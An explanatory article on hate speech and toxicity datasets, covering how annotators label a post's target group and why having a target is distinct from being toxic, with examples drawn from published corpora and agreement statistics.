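# Who Counts as the Target of a Hateful Post, and Why Having a Target Differs from Being Toxic

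## Hate speech, toxicity and the datasets that label them

Hate speech detection means using software to find posts that attack people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. Toxicity detection is broader and covers rude and abusive posts whether or not they involve a group. Moderators use this software to decide which comments to review first, and researchers use it to measure abuse across millions of posts or to check the output of chatbots. Most of these programs learn from labelled datasets, which are collections of posts that annotators have marked according to written instructions. Some datasets mark only whether a post is hateful or toxic, while others also mark its target, meaning the group that the post is directed at or about.

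A program that learns this way can learn only the distinctions its labels make. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) review a decade of such datasets in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*. They treat data quality as an upper limit on the performance of any model trained on the data, so how the labels are made matters a good deal.

### How people make a labelled dataset

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) shows the usual steps in building a dataset. The team wanted to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They downloaded 467,660 comments from the accounts of six political parties and removed duplicates, near-empty comments and comments in other languages, which left 277,902. Most of these had nothing to do with immigration, so the team used a language model to pick out the 25,974 that did. They drew 5,000 of these for people to read, oversampling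 comments that another model had marked as hostile because a random sample would have contained too few hostile comments for a program to learn from. The dataset's base rate (the share of posts that carry a given label) is therefore a poor guide to how common such comments are on TikTok.

Six paid crowdworkers then answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment they read. Does it refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy? And does it portray these groups negatively, for instance through stereotypes or by blaming them for economic problems? A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. An annotation guideline consists of questions like these, with their definitions and answer options.

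People disagree about such comments, so researchers have to combine their answers. Hakimi and colleagues gave 1,200 of the comments to at least three readers each and took the majority vote. On the 950 comments that exactly three people read, agreement was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. That is moderate and fairly normal for this kind of work. Majority voting hides the disagreement, and some teams prefer to keep it. In *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained their models on "soft" labels. If three out of four annotators thought a comment targeted a religious group, the label was 0.75. They still used majority votes to score the results.

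Hakimi and colleagues also used a language model as an annotator. They put their two questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28. The human labels on 5,000 comments cost $416. Programs trained on the large machine-labelled set beat programs trained on 3,800 human labels in three of four comparisons, all scored against human majority votes.

### How a classifier learns from the labels

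A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a post. Current classifiers usually start from a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text and can turn a post into a long list of numbers. A small additional layer converts those numbers into a probability, such as 0.3 that the post is anti-immigrant. During training, the software compares this probability with the annotators' label and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error, repeating this over thousands of posts. The researchers then choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which the classifier assigns the label, and test it on posts they held back from training.

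In this procedure the classifier is trained only on posts and labels, not on the guideline or the definition behind it. If the annotators applied a different standard from the one the designers published, the classifier learns the annotators' standard.

### Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech

The best-known definition of toxicity illustrates that gap. It comes from Perspective API, a free service that scores comments from 0 to 1 for publishers, platforms and researchers. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run the service since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* page defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

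Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API in a few weeks, on 31 December 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help in moving to another service. Perspective's definition of toxicity will stay in use after that because so much work depends on it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the API, and they have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still examine them. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so uses the same notion of toxicity.

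Read strictly, the published definition requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that, under the instructions to annotators, either condition is enough. A rude joke that everybody enjoys could therefore be labeled toxic in the training data. They also doubt that toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media.

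No version mentions a group. "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here" is toxic, and it concerns one person about whom the reader knows nothing. Perspective API does offer separate scores for "identity attack", insult, profanity and threat. But the identity attack score is a single number, so a moderator cannot tell from it which identity was attacked.

Offensive language is a looser term with no agreed definition. It usually means wording that many readers would find vulgar or insulting, including swear words and slurs, whatever the writer's purpose. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of people who quote rap lyrics, who may use words that are highly offensive to some groups without attacking anybody.

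Hate speech is different because its definition includes a group. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* applies the term to communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, "on the basis of who they are", meaning their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. This is a working definition, not a legal one; international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The insult above would count only if the writer tied it to something like the victim's religion. Without that link, even a very nasty insult is toxic but not hate speech in this sense.

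Researchers do not always distinguish hate speech from toxicity. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, complain that the literature uses some of the terms for harmful language interchangeably or treats one as a type of another. In their own scheme, toxicity includes hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment, and only hate speech must have a target. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that use Perspective API's toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech, without mentioning that the two differ. This method will count a lot of ordinary rudeness as hate speech.

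### Early datasets and the hidden target

Two of the most influential early hate speech datasets did not directly record which group a post involved, which is surprising if hate speech always involves one.

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) collected tweets over two months by searching for terms that often appeared near abuse, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist remarks. They labelled 16,914 tweets, 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. Their guideline listed eleven criteria, and a tweet had to meet only one to qualify, for example by using a sexist or racial slur, attacking a minority or trying to silence one.

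The label "sexist" here marks a tweet as harmful and suggests that the harm has to do with gender. Sachdeva and colleagues describe labels of this kind as specifying the target implicitly. They do so only roughly. The most common words in the tweets labelled "racist" included "islam", "muslims" and "jews", so the label covered hostility to religious groups as well as racial ones, and readers cannot tell from it which group a given tweet was about. Each tweet received exactly one label, so a tweet that was both racist and sexist had to go under one heading.

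The label for harmless tweets, "neither", gives no hint of which group a tweet is about. Waseem and Hovy quote one whose author argues that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing. It is about Muslims but does them no harm, so it belongs under "neither", together with thousands of tweets about other things. A classifier that learns from these labels can separate "this is about Muslims" from "this is hostile to Muslims" only by the wording of the examples it sees. In Waseem and Hovy's classifier, the strongest clues to racism were mostly fragments of the words "Islam" and "Muslim", which any discussion of Islam would contain.

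Davidson and colleagues instead wanted to separate hate speech from offensive language, which they thought earlier work had confused. They gathered tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of words that internet users had identified as hate speech, and had at least three crowdworkers label each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. A majority vote determined the labels for 24,802 tweets. Only 5% were labeled hate speech, while 76% were labeled offensive, which suggests that searching for listed words is a poor way to identify hate speech.

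Davidson and colleagues' definition of hate speech refers to hatred "towards a targeted group", so crowdworkers who chose that label had to have some group in mind, but the form had no place to record it. The researchers noticed that people tended to judge racist and homophobic terms as hateful and terms that demean women as merely offensive, so the group seemed to influence the judgement of harm. With a target label, the researchers could have counted how often this happened instead of relying on reading examples.

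Other researchers soon began adding the missing label. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) describes a 2018 English dataset by ElSherief and colleagues that records whether hate speech discriminates by ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or some other category.

### Several labels for one post, and how to score them

One post may insult both women and Muslims, and another may target no group, so a classifier that gives each post exactly one label is unsuitable for recording targets. Multi-label classification instead makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each group. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2024) represents these decisions as a label vector y in {0,1}^|G|, where G is the set of groups and y[g] = 1 means that the post targets group g. If the groups are women, Muslims and immigrants, in that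 order, the first post gets (1, 1, 0) and the second gets (0, 0, 0). The classifier predicts the whole vector.

Researchers usually score each group separately, using three numbers. Precision is the share of the classifier's yes answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true cases that the classifier finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose annotators have marked 100 posts, and a classifier then labels the same posts for two groups:

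| Group | Posts the annotators marked | Posts the classifier marked | Posts both marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 10 | 12 | 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Women | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 0.90 |

The macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores with equal weight for each group, is 0.81. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because a classifier that never answered "Muslims" would still be right about that group on 90 of the 100 posts, even though its recall for the group would be zero.

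An overall score can similarly hide poor results on a rare label. Davidson and colleagues' best classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its F1 for hate speech alone was about 0.51. Its recall for hate speech was 0.61 and its precision was 0.44, so more than half of the tweets it labeled hate speech were something else. The overall score was high because three quarters of the tweets were labeled offensive, and the classifier did well on those.

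### Whom does it concern, and is it harmful?

Hakimi and colleagues first asked readers for a single verdict on whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was only 0.175 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that, like alpha, puts chance at 0. They then split the question in two, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement in the next trial reached 0.49 on alpha, an increase too large to be explained by the difference between the two coefficients. Readers also agreed more on the first question (0.57 to 0.59) than on the second (0.43 to 0.49). The split helped the machine annotator, GPT-5.2, too. Human readers confirmed 49% of the comments it had marked as hostile when it answered a single question, and 61% when it answered the two separately.

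This is one topic in one language, but it fits the view of Gupta and colleagues that finding a post's target is a separate task from judging whether the post is toxic. Annotators can label any post for whom it concerns and, separately, for whether it is harmful. Waseem and Hovy combined both judgments in a single label, while Davidson and colleagues recorded only the judgment about harm.

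## What it means for a post to be directed at or about a group

Annotators for the Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) corpus answered separate questions about a comment's target and its harmfulness. The corpus holds 50,070 English comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labeled by 11,143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the form they filled in. The form's key question was "Is the comment above directed at or about any individual or groups based on", followed by a list of characteristics such as religion and age. In this corpus, a comment's target is whatever group the annotators ticked in reply.

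### The target question

Kennedy and colleagues print seven categories. Sachdeva and colleagues, who later trained classifiers on the corpus, list an eighth, political identity, which is also in the published data. Annotators could tick several categories or choose "none of the above". For each category they ticked, they then chose from a list of sub-groups:

| Category | Sub-groups on the form |
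|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Native American, Pacific Islander, white |
| Religion | Atheists, Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews, Mormons, Muslims |
| National origin or citizenship | A specific country, immigrants, migrant workers, undocumented people |
| Gender | Men, women, non-binary people, transgender men, transgender women, transgender people in general |
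| Sexual orientation | Bisexual, gay, heterosexual, lesbian |
| Age | Five bands, from children to people of 65 and over |
| Disability | Physical, cognitive, mental health, sight, hearing, or no specific disability |

Every list also had an "Other" box for groups the researchers had not thought of. The published lists give no sub-groups for political identity.

The words "based on" exclude comments about someone who merely belongs to a group. A complaint about Barack Obama's tax policy is about a Black man, but not because he is Black, so race should stay unticked. The data do not show whether a comment marked "none of the above" involves no group at all or a group outside the categories, such as landlords or vegans.

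Annotators can judge fairly consistently whether a post is directed at or about a group for most categories, though not for age. Sachdeva and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for religion, between 0.67 and 0.75 for disability, sexual orientation, gender and race, 0.57 for national origin and 0.34 for age. Hakimi and colleagues found about the same agreement as for national origin when they asked whether German comments referred to immigrants.

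### A scale from genocide to support

Kennedy and colleagues wanted to place each comment on a continuous scale of hatefulness, much as a thermometer places a day on a scale of heat. They first sketched eight levels and picked ten comments to illustrate each. The last column gives the score that one example from each level eventually received:

| Level | What the comment does | Score of one example |
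|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Supports killing a group, or much of it | 2.69 |
| Violence | Threatens or supports hurting members of a group | 2.55 |
| Dehumanization | Likens a group to animals, insects or disease | 1.51 |
| Hostility | Insults a group or uses slurs | 1.18 |
| Bias | Shows prejudice against a group | 0.90 |
| Neutral | Refers to a group without harm | −0.50 |
| Supportive | Expresses respect, pride or solidarity | −2.99 |
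| Counterspeech | Answers hate speech and tries to weaken it | −0.82 |

Annotators did not choose a level themselves. They rated each comment on ten items, including its sentiment, whether it insulted the group, and whether it called for violence. A statistical model then combined the ratings into a score. The model belongs to the Rasch family, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, and its equation is:

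log(p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that annotator j gives comment n rating k on item i rather than the next rating down. θ_n is the comment's hatefulness, the quantity the researchers wanted. δ_i is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the item, α_j is how reluctant the annotator is to give hateful ratings, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up from rating k−1 to k. Because the annotator has a separate term, a comment does not get a low score merely because its annotators were lenient.

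The insult item has a difficulty of −0.94, and the genocide item has a difficulty of 3.11. For the same comment and annotator, if the steps between ratings are equally hard, the odds of the higher rating are e^4.05, or about 57, times as high on the insult item. That seems right, since many comments insult a group without calling for its extermination.

The scale would not work if only hateful comments could have targets. Eight of the ten items concern "the group(s) you previously identified", and annotators who had ticked "none of the above" skipped all eight. One runs from "strongly attacking" the group to "strongly defending" it, and another from "strongly disrespectful" to "strongly respectful". If the rules allowed a target only where there was hate, an annotator reading a comment that defends Muslims would identify no group and skip the items on which the comment would have scored as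 supportive. The bottom of the scale would then have almost no ratings.

Annotators in a hurry could also skip to save time. Each annotator read 26 comments, at least six of which had a target by design, but one cluster found a target in only about one. Kennedy and colleagues excluded everyone who found targets in fewer than 20% of comments. This check and others for erratic or careless work are part of the reason the public version has 39,565 comments instead of 50,070.

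The supportive end of the scale is less settled than the hateful end. The original sketch put counterspeech furthest from hate, but in the table the supportive example scores far lower than the counterspeech one. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) puts supportive speech furthest from hate instead and drops the bias level. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* suggests reading scores above 0.5 as hate speech, scores below −1 as counterspeech or support, and scores in between as neutral or ambiguous. By that rule the counterspeech example, at −0.82, is neutral or ambiguous, which is understandable, since people who answer hate speech often sound angry and repeat some of its words.

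### "At" and "about"

A writer directs a comment at a group by addressing its members, as in "go back where you came from". A comment is about a group when the writer says something about its members, whoever the audience is.

Gupta and colleagues print examples from the corpus of comments directed at a group and comments about one. One writer tells a "jihadi" who supposedly hates America to go back to a hole, and the comment is labeled as targeting Middle Eastern people. Another writes that hiring in the western world puts women and non-white people at a disadvantage. This comment is about those people but not addressed to them, and its labels include every racial group on the form except white people.

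Annotators gave a single answer covering both relations, so the target label alone doesn't show whether a comment was directed at a group or about it. Sachdeva and colleagues, who made the corpus, sometimes mention only the first relation. They explain "target" as the identity group that a comment "speaks to", which, taken literally, would leave out the comment about hiring.

### The target and the other people involved

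Suppose a resident replies to a mayor on Twitter: "Clear out the Roma camp by the river, they steal everything." The accusation is about Roma people, so they are the target. The mayor is the addressee, the person the resident is speaking to. Researchers are tempted to treat the addressee as the target because platforms record who replied to whom, whereas someone has to read the post to identify the target.

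Hua, Ristenpart and Naaman measured how much error this causes in *Towards Measuring Adversarial Twitter Interactions against Candidates in the US Midterm Elections* (2020). They collected 1.7 million tweets involving 786 candidates for the US House of Representatives in 2018 and used Perspective API to flag the toxic ones. They then read samples of 100 flagged tweets to see whom the writer was attacking. They use "target" to mean an individual politician, which is narrower than its meaning in the MHS corpus. Of 100 flagged replies, 97 were hostile, but only 75 were hostile to the candidate who received the reply. Of 100 flagged tweets that merely mentioned a candidate, 94 were hostile, but only 56 were hostile to the candidate mentioned.

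The worst case was Omar Navarro, a Republican running against the well-known Democrat Maxine Waters. Of 100 flagged replies to Navarro, 91 were hostile, but only 18 attacked him. Many of the hostile replies came from people who disliked Waters and agreed with Navarro. Using a count of toxic replies to measure hostility toward Navarro would have overstated it about fivefold.

Hua and colleagues made attribution more accurate by guessing each writer's party and counting a hostile tweet as an attack only if the writer favoured the other side. Among flagged replies that they could classify this way, the share of correct attributions rose from 74% to 93%, but for mentions it rose only from 58% to 68%. The method depends on American elections having two sides, and no equally simple clue shows whether the writer of a reply is attacking Roma people or the mayor.

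The audience, by contrast, is the people the writer hopes to reach. Gupta and colleagues point out that in marketing and recommendation, the "target group" is the group likely to find the content relevant. The audience for a Diwali sale advertisement is Hindus, even if nothing in it is about them. Hate speech may have an audience entirely separate from its target. Kennedy and colleagues note that extremist communities use hate speech to recruit, and the recruits are not the people under attack.

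A victim is somebody who suffers harm. If the mayor clears the camp, the families who lose their homes are victims whether or not they saw the tweet. If nobody reads the tweet, it still has a target but perhaps no victim. A supportive comment also has a target, and normally no victim. Kennedy and colleagues cite the argument that racist or antisemitic speech can have cumulative effects on people born long after it first appeared. Annotators can't identify that harm from a comment, which is a good practical reason not to ask about victims in a question about targets.

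Finally, a post may name a group without being about it. "The museum's Roma exhibition closes on Sunday" is about an exhibition's schedule. This is an identity mention, and on a strict reading of the MHS question it has no target. But Kennedy and colleagues describe the question as establishing whether a comment "targets" a protected group, then write a few lines later that annotators skipped the remaining items if no groups were "mentioned". Annotators may well have treated mentions as targets too.

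### Attacks on one person as a member of a group

The MHS question covers both individuals and groups, so an attack on one person can also target a group. Telling a colleague that she is useless because women cannot do the job targets women as well as her. If the writer leaves out the reason, an annotator should choose "none of the above", however cruel the message is.

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, draw a related distinction between directed and generalized abuse. Directed abuse is aimed at a specific person or entity, whom the writer names, tags or calls "you", and generalized abuse at a whole category of people, such as an ethnic group. This sense of "directed" is narrower than the one in "directed at or about". A tweet that uses slurs for Latinos and tells a particular user to get back across the border is directed. A remark that most of "them" come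 north and are good only for mowing lawns is generalized. In the MHS corpus, both would have Latinos as the target. "Go kill yourself" is directed abuse with no target group.

The vocabulary is even more confusing in the wider literature. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, allows for abuse with no target, such as swearing at nothing in particular. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) has a category called "directness", which describes whether abuse is explicit or implicit, not whom it is aimed at.

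One reason to separate directed from generalized abuse is that annotators may find directed abuse easier to judge. Waseem and colleagues expected this because annotators can see who the victim is. They cite 93% agreement in a study of cyberbullying, compared with kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only the kappas correct for chance agreement.

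In *Hate Lingo*, ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) applied the distinction to hate speech on Twitter. To find directed hate, they searched for slurs and other terms from Hatebase and kept tweets that tagged another account and contained "you" or a variant of it. They also required Perspective API scores of at least 0.8 for toxicity and 0.5 for attacking a fellow commenter. Crowdworkers judged 94.3% of a sample of the resulting 28,318 tweets to be aimed at an individual, so tags and pronouns are a decent way to find directed hate when the filter is this strict.

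The researchers concluded that directed hate is angrier and more informal, while generalized hate is mostly about religion and uses more words such as "kill" and "exterminate". Religion accounts for 1,444 of their 2,543 generalized tweets and only 380 of 29,086 directed ones. But the two sets came largely from different sources. At least 1,271 of the 1,444 tweets must have come from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, in which hostility to Muslims was common, because all the other sources together supplied only 173 tweets about religion. The anger of the directed tweets is also not very surprising, because the filter selected for toxicity and personal attack. The definitions are useful, but we can learn little from these figures about how often each religion or gender attracts each kind of hate.

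Some researchers exclude attacks on individuals altogether. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, told their annotators that abuse of a single member of a group is not abuse of the group. Under their rules, an insult to Donald Trump does not target Republicans, though an insult to "Trumpsters" does target Trump's supporters. This is simpler to apply than the MHS approach because annotators don't have to decide why the writer attacked the person. However, a racist message to one Black user might have no recorded target.

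### Hard cases

Posts in which people describe themselves are a fairly easy case. The writer can belong to the target group, and nobody needs to be under attack. In one comment in the MHS corpus, the writer mentions being Chinese, having dark skin and living among friends of different races in Singapore. Its label gives Asian people as the target, and it is not toxic. Kennedy and colleagues use a comment beginning "I'm bi. And a good listener" as their example of supportive speech. The definition does not settle how much self-description is enough. If a reviewer writes "as a mother of three, I would return this pushchair", one annotator might tick gender because the reviewer mentions being a mother, and another might leave it blank because the comment is about a pushchair.

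Counterspeech that repeats a slur is harder to label. A keyword search by ElSherief and colleagues returned two tweets with the same anti-Black slur. In one, the writer threatened another user, and in the other, the writer mocked somebody for thinking that an apology excuses using the word. Under the MHS definition, an annotator can mark Black people as the target of the second tweet and then answer "defending" on the later item. That is an advantage over datasets that record targets only for hateful posts, where the tweet would have no target. But the writer criticises one user's behaviour and makes no claim about Black people, so an annotator could also reasonably tick no group. Kennedy and colleagues' example of counterspeech is much easier to label because its writer argues openly that Muslims are not dangerous.

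The MHS form's yes-or-no item on hate speech, whose wording comes from an earlier study by Siegel and colleagues, counts a slur as hate speech whether or not the person it is aimed at belongs to the group it insults. Its example is calling Trump a homophobic or racist name. The target question has no such instruction. If a writer mistakes a Sikh for a Muslim and attacks him as one, "based on religion" fits well enough, and Muslims are the natural answer. A writer who calls Trump a homophobic name probably does not believe that he is gay. The insult works only by treating gayness as shameful, so one could argue that the comment is about gay people, but the question does not require that reading.

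The form's design may have determined how annotators labeled many of these cases. The software underlined known slurs, and annotators who moved the mouse over one saw a note that it might be a slur against a named group. The researchers added the notes to help people who did not know the rarer slurs, but the notes probably also led annotators to tick the named group even when the person under attack did not belong to it.

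The same notes would have appeared over reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. Waseem and colleagues observe that people who suffer abuse sometimes use abusive terms too. If a gay man cheerfully applies such a word to himself and his friends, the comment concerns people on the basis of sexual orientation, so it has a target and should score as neutral or supportive. But annotators rated the text of a comment and usually could not tell who had written it. When the word is just a casual way to address a friend, the comment may not be about the group in any useful sense. The hate speech item adds to the difficulty because it counts a slur "toward any person or group" as hate speech, which read literally includes the friendly use.

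Coded language poses nearly the opposite problem, because it targets a group without naming it. Waseem and colleagues give the example of internet users who wrote "skypes" for Jews and "Google" for African Americans. The definition covers such cases because it depends on whom the comment is about, whatever words the writer chose, so a call to gas the "skypes" targets Jews. But an annotator has to know the code. The slur notes help only with codes the researchers have already listed, and the corpus, which dates from 2019, has no examples of "kung flu".

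With some indirect remarks, even a well-informed annotator can be sure that there is a target but not know which group to select. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* gives the example "Someone of your background must find this task challenging". The remark is clearly about a person's membership of some group, but "background" could mean race, nationality, religion or class, and class is not on the MHS form.

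The wording matters most when a post criticizes a religion's doctrine or a state's policy. Parent and colleagues count criticism of the people who hold a belief as abuse of a group, but not criticism of the belief or policy itself. By this rule, "gun control is stupid" has no target, but "people who believe in gun control are stupid" does. They also exclude government bodies such as the FBI, reasoning that the people who work there do not necessarily identify with them.

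The MHS question supports the same reading, because it concerns individuals and groups, and a doctrine is neither. Someone who writes that the Trinity makes no logical sense has not said anything about Christians. But the form offered annotators a box marked "religion", and its sub-groups under national origin included "a specific country". An annotator reading an attack on China's trade policy could easily tick the country box, although the comment is about a government. No rule will sort some sentences. "Islam is violent" might be a claim about scripture or about Muslims, and often the writer has not decided which.

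### Is a target just a topic?

One objection to this usage is that if a comment targets every group it is about, "target" seems to be just a dramatic word for "topic". A news report on Hindu voters would target Hindus, and so would a history of Hindu temples. The comment on hiring has six racial groups as targets, though it is sympathetic to the people it describes. In ordinary English a target is something one aims at, so a reader who learns that thousands of comments "target" women will assume the writers were attacking them.

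The definition should keep "about", because much generalized hate passes between people outside the group. A definition limited to speech directed at the group's members would miss the tweet to the mayor and the call to gas the "skypes". If "about" applied only to hostile comments, annotators would have to decide whether a comment was hostile before they could say whom it concerned, which would again mix the two judgements.

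The notes to BenjaminOcampo's *ISHate*, a hate speech dataset, give a softer option, in which the target of a non-hateful message can be the group it is "directed to without attacking". This includes supportive messages addressed to a group but may exclude those that are only about it.

Target and topic also differ more often than the objection implies. A history of Hindu temple architecture has Hinduism as its topic but may say nothing about Hindus as people. A football fan who calls the referee a homophobic name is talking about football, yet many annotators would say that the comment targets gay people. A topic label would misidentify the target in both cases. Agreement between annotators cannot establish that they identified the target rather than the topic. The alpha of 0.80 for religion shows that people ticked the same boxes, but they could have done so by noticing the topic.

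The best reply is that the target question only has to identify a group, because later items establish whether the comment attacks or defends that group. Together the answers can separate a threat against Muslims from a defence of them while recording that both concern Muslims. This reply seems right, but part of the objection still holds. For comments with no hostility in them, an MHS target is very close to a topic label restricted to groups of people. This is not a problem as long as researchers who count targets also check the ratings. If they count only the target labels and report the total as attacks on women, that total will include comments that defended women.

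## Why having a target and being toxic are separate properties

Annotators for the MHS corpus named a comment's target before they rated how the comment treated that group. Gupta and colleagues generalize from this design, calling target-group detection (predicting which groups a post targets) "distinct" and "separable" from any later task that uses the answer, including deciding whether the post is toxic. The claim is right, but having a target and being toxic still often occur together, even though they are separate in meaning.

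### Three comments from the MHS corpus

The argument starts from the definition of a target as a group that a post is "directed at or about". Nothing in that wording mentions harm, so a post could in principle have a target without being toxic. Gupta and colleagues show that such posts exist by printing three comments from the corpus with their labels:

| Comment | Groups targeted | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|
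| A dark-skinned Chinese writer agrees that people in Singapore have friends of other races and religions | Asian | No |
| A writer says that hiring in the western world disadvantages women and non-white people | Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Native American, Pacific Islander | No |
| A writer tells an "America hating jihadi" to go back to the hole they crawled out of | Middle Eastern | Yes |

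The labels cover only racial groups, which is why women are missing from the second row.

The comments about Singapore, hiring and the jihadi all have racial targets, but only the one about the jihadi is toxic. Either of the other two is enough to show that a post can have a target without being toxic, so the target label alone cannot determine whether a post is toxic.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a post's target is "independent of the downstream task", meaning whatever the label is later used for, such as judging toxicity. In their experiments, they train classifiers on the corpus's target labels without using its toxicity labels. This shows that a researcher can run the two tasks separately, but a classifier trained this way may still learn to associate a target with toxicity. If most of the training posts about a group contain slurs, the classifier may come to rely on the slurs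 to recognise the group, and then miss posts that discuss the group politely.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that, under the wider definition, mistaking a post about Latino people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse, because "Black" and "Latino" are simply two possible answers. If "targeted" meant "attacked", missing a target would arguably be worse than a false alarm, because it would leave a group unprotected. Their conclusion seems right for confusions between groups, but they also treat a missed target and a false one as equally bad. That is less obvious, because the harm depends on how people use the label. A moderator who uses it to decide which posts to read will never see the ones the program misses, but can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

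Target labels on harmless posts have practical uses. Fact-checkers with too many claims to check may start with those that could hurt a specific group, and such claims can be polite. Researchers who suspect a toxicity detector of being unfair to Muslims need harmless posts about Muslims to test it on. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) ran a test of this kind. For each community, it took harmless posts that mentioned the community and toxic posts that did not, and measured how well a detector could tell them apart. A detector that treats a community's name as a sign of toxicity does badly. The test was possible only because annotators had marked the communities in harmless posts as well as hateful ones.

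### Toxic posts with no group target

None of the three comments is toxic without having a target. Gupta and colleagues' experiments include no such comment either, because they used only comments that target at least one group. Their evidence alone does not rule out the possibility that toxicity always involves a group.

Atil and colleagues give the example of a post in which a K-pop fan swears at other fans and tells them to stay away from the band BTS. The post is aggressive, but it does not target a social group. They also include plainer cases in their guidelines for annotators, such as "You always suck", which they count as a psychological threat and therefore as toxic.

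Some toxic posts are not about a person. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), human readers marked 112 of 766 posts as toxic. The researchers' toxicity detector missed 24 of them. Nine of those 24 expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often by calling it "slop", and another three quoted AI-generated text or vented without a clear target. Contempt for a picture doesn't target a group of people, although whoever posted the picture may take it personally. These counts cover only the 24 missed posts, so they don't show how common such contempt was in the whole sample.

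With these cases added, all four combinations of the two properties have examples:

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a group target** | The comment telling a "jihadi" to go back to a hole | The comment about discrimination in hiring |
| **Has no group target** | "You always suck" | "The bus was late again" |

The bottom-left cell also counts against another claim by Gupta and colleagues, that identifying a post's target is "a necessary precursor" to judging whether it is toxic. This is true for some posts. They mention a phrase that literally describes a damp back but is also a slur for Latino people, so a reader has to work out whether the post is about Latino people or a swimmer before deciding whether it is offensive. But a reader can tell that "You always suck" is unpleasant without identifying a group. The target is useful evidence about toxicity in many posts but irrelevant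 in others.

Hate speech is an exception because by definition it has a target, so it cannot occupy the bottom-left cell. It is therefore wrong to say, without qualification, that having a target and being hateful are independent.

But a post can have a target without being hate speech, as the comment about hiring does. A moderator could therefore use a reliable target label to help rule out hate speech when a post has no target, but never to establish that a post is hateful.

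The absence of a target rules out hate speech only if annotators use "target" in the same sense as the definition of hate speech. Atil and colleagues define hate speech as discriminatory language towards "a group or an individual", but they told their annotators to choose "no target" when a post was aimed at an individual, and not to infer a social group for that person. As with Parent and colleagues' rule, a moderator who ruled out every post labelled "no target" would also rule out a racist message to one man.

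### Independence in meaning and independence in numbers

The word "independent" can mean two things here. Two labels are conceptually independent if neither entails the other, and the four examples establish that for target and toxicity. They are statistically independent if knowing one does not change the probability of the other. For these labels, that would mean:

P(toxic | has a target) = P(toxic | has no target)

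Two properties can be separate and still be statistically connected. Some dentists are poor and some plumbers are rich, but dentists are still richer than average. No single example can refute a connection like this, so the only way to look for one is to count how often the two properties occur together and apart.

TRuST, a dataset built by Atil and colleagues, is suitable for counting because every post is labelled for both target and toxicity, and many posts have no target. It holds nearly 300,000 English texts from five older datasets, some written by people and some by a language model. Models labelled most of them, but six undergraduates labelled 11,498 by hand. For each text, the students first chose a target from 24 options, including "no target", and then judged whether the text was toxic. They agreed somewhat more on the target (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66) than on toxicity (0.56).

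The totals and percentages that Atil and colleagues publish for the hand-labelled texts imply these counts:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Has a target** | 3,929 | 3,448 | 7,377 | 53% |
| **Has no target** | 1,577 | 2,544 | 4,121 | 38% |
| **All** | 5,506 | 5,992 | 11,498 | 48% |

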